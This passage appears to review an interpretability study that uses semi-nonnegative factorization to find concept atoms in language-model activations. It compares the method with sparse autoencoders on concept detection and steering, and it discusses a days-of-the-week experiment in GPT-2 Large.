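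The training data were 200 sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts, and the dictionaries had 100 to 400 atoms. The baselines were the public Llama Scope and Gemma Scope SAEs, SAEs with 100 atoms trained on the same sentences, and a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept.

For concept detection, GPT-4o-mini described each atom from the text that activated it most, and wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that did not. The score is the logarithm of the atom's average peak cosine similarity to the fitting sentences divided by its average for the others. More than 75% of atoms scored above zero in most cases. On Llama, the average score ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last, which correspond to ratios of about 20 and 1.6 if the logarithm is natural. The factorization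 scored about as well as the public SAEs or better, and higher than the small SAEs.

These scores are evidence for the atoms more than for the coefficients, because the test used cosine similarity instead of the nonnegative coefficients. The small SAEs were also a weak baseline. Shafran, Geiger and Geva report that SAE training was unstable with so few atoms and sentences, although they trained 252 SAEs to find good ones.

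The steering test used the same opening words and rating scale as the MFA experiment, with seven strengths and both signs for each atom. The factorization beat the SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or exceeded the supervised method. Its average scores on Llama were still low for a scale that ends at 2:

| Layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

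Trying both signs means some of the successful edits may have subtracted an atom. A nonnegative code describes what is present, but a researcher can still steer in the opposite direction.

An experiment on days of the week is the most relevant to whether coefficients should be treated as shares of a fixed total. The atoms for the seven days had a core of neurons in common, and each also had its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying only Sunday's own neurons raised "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six by 0.4 to 2.0. The other days behaved similarly, with two small exceptions. Strengthening one alternative can therefore lower the others in the model's output even though their strengths have no fixed total.

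Moving a share from Monday to Sunday would change the activation by a multiple of d_Sunday − d_Monday. The neurons common to both days largely cancel in this difference, leaving mainly the neurons that distinguish them. This transfer would be a natural way to test shares inside a group, and it requires only the atoms of a nonnegative dictionary.

These dictionaries all had at most 500 atoms, whereas a public SAE has tens of thousands. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons between semi-nonnegative factorization and SAEs at large scale remain limited.
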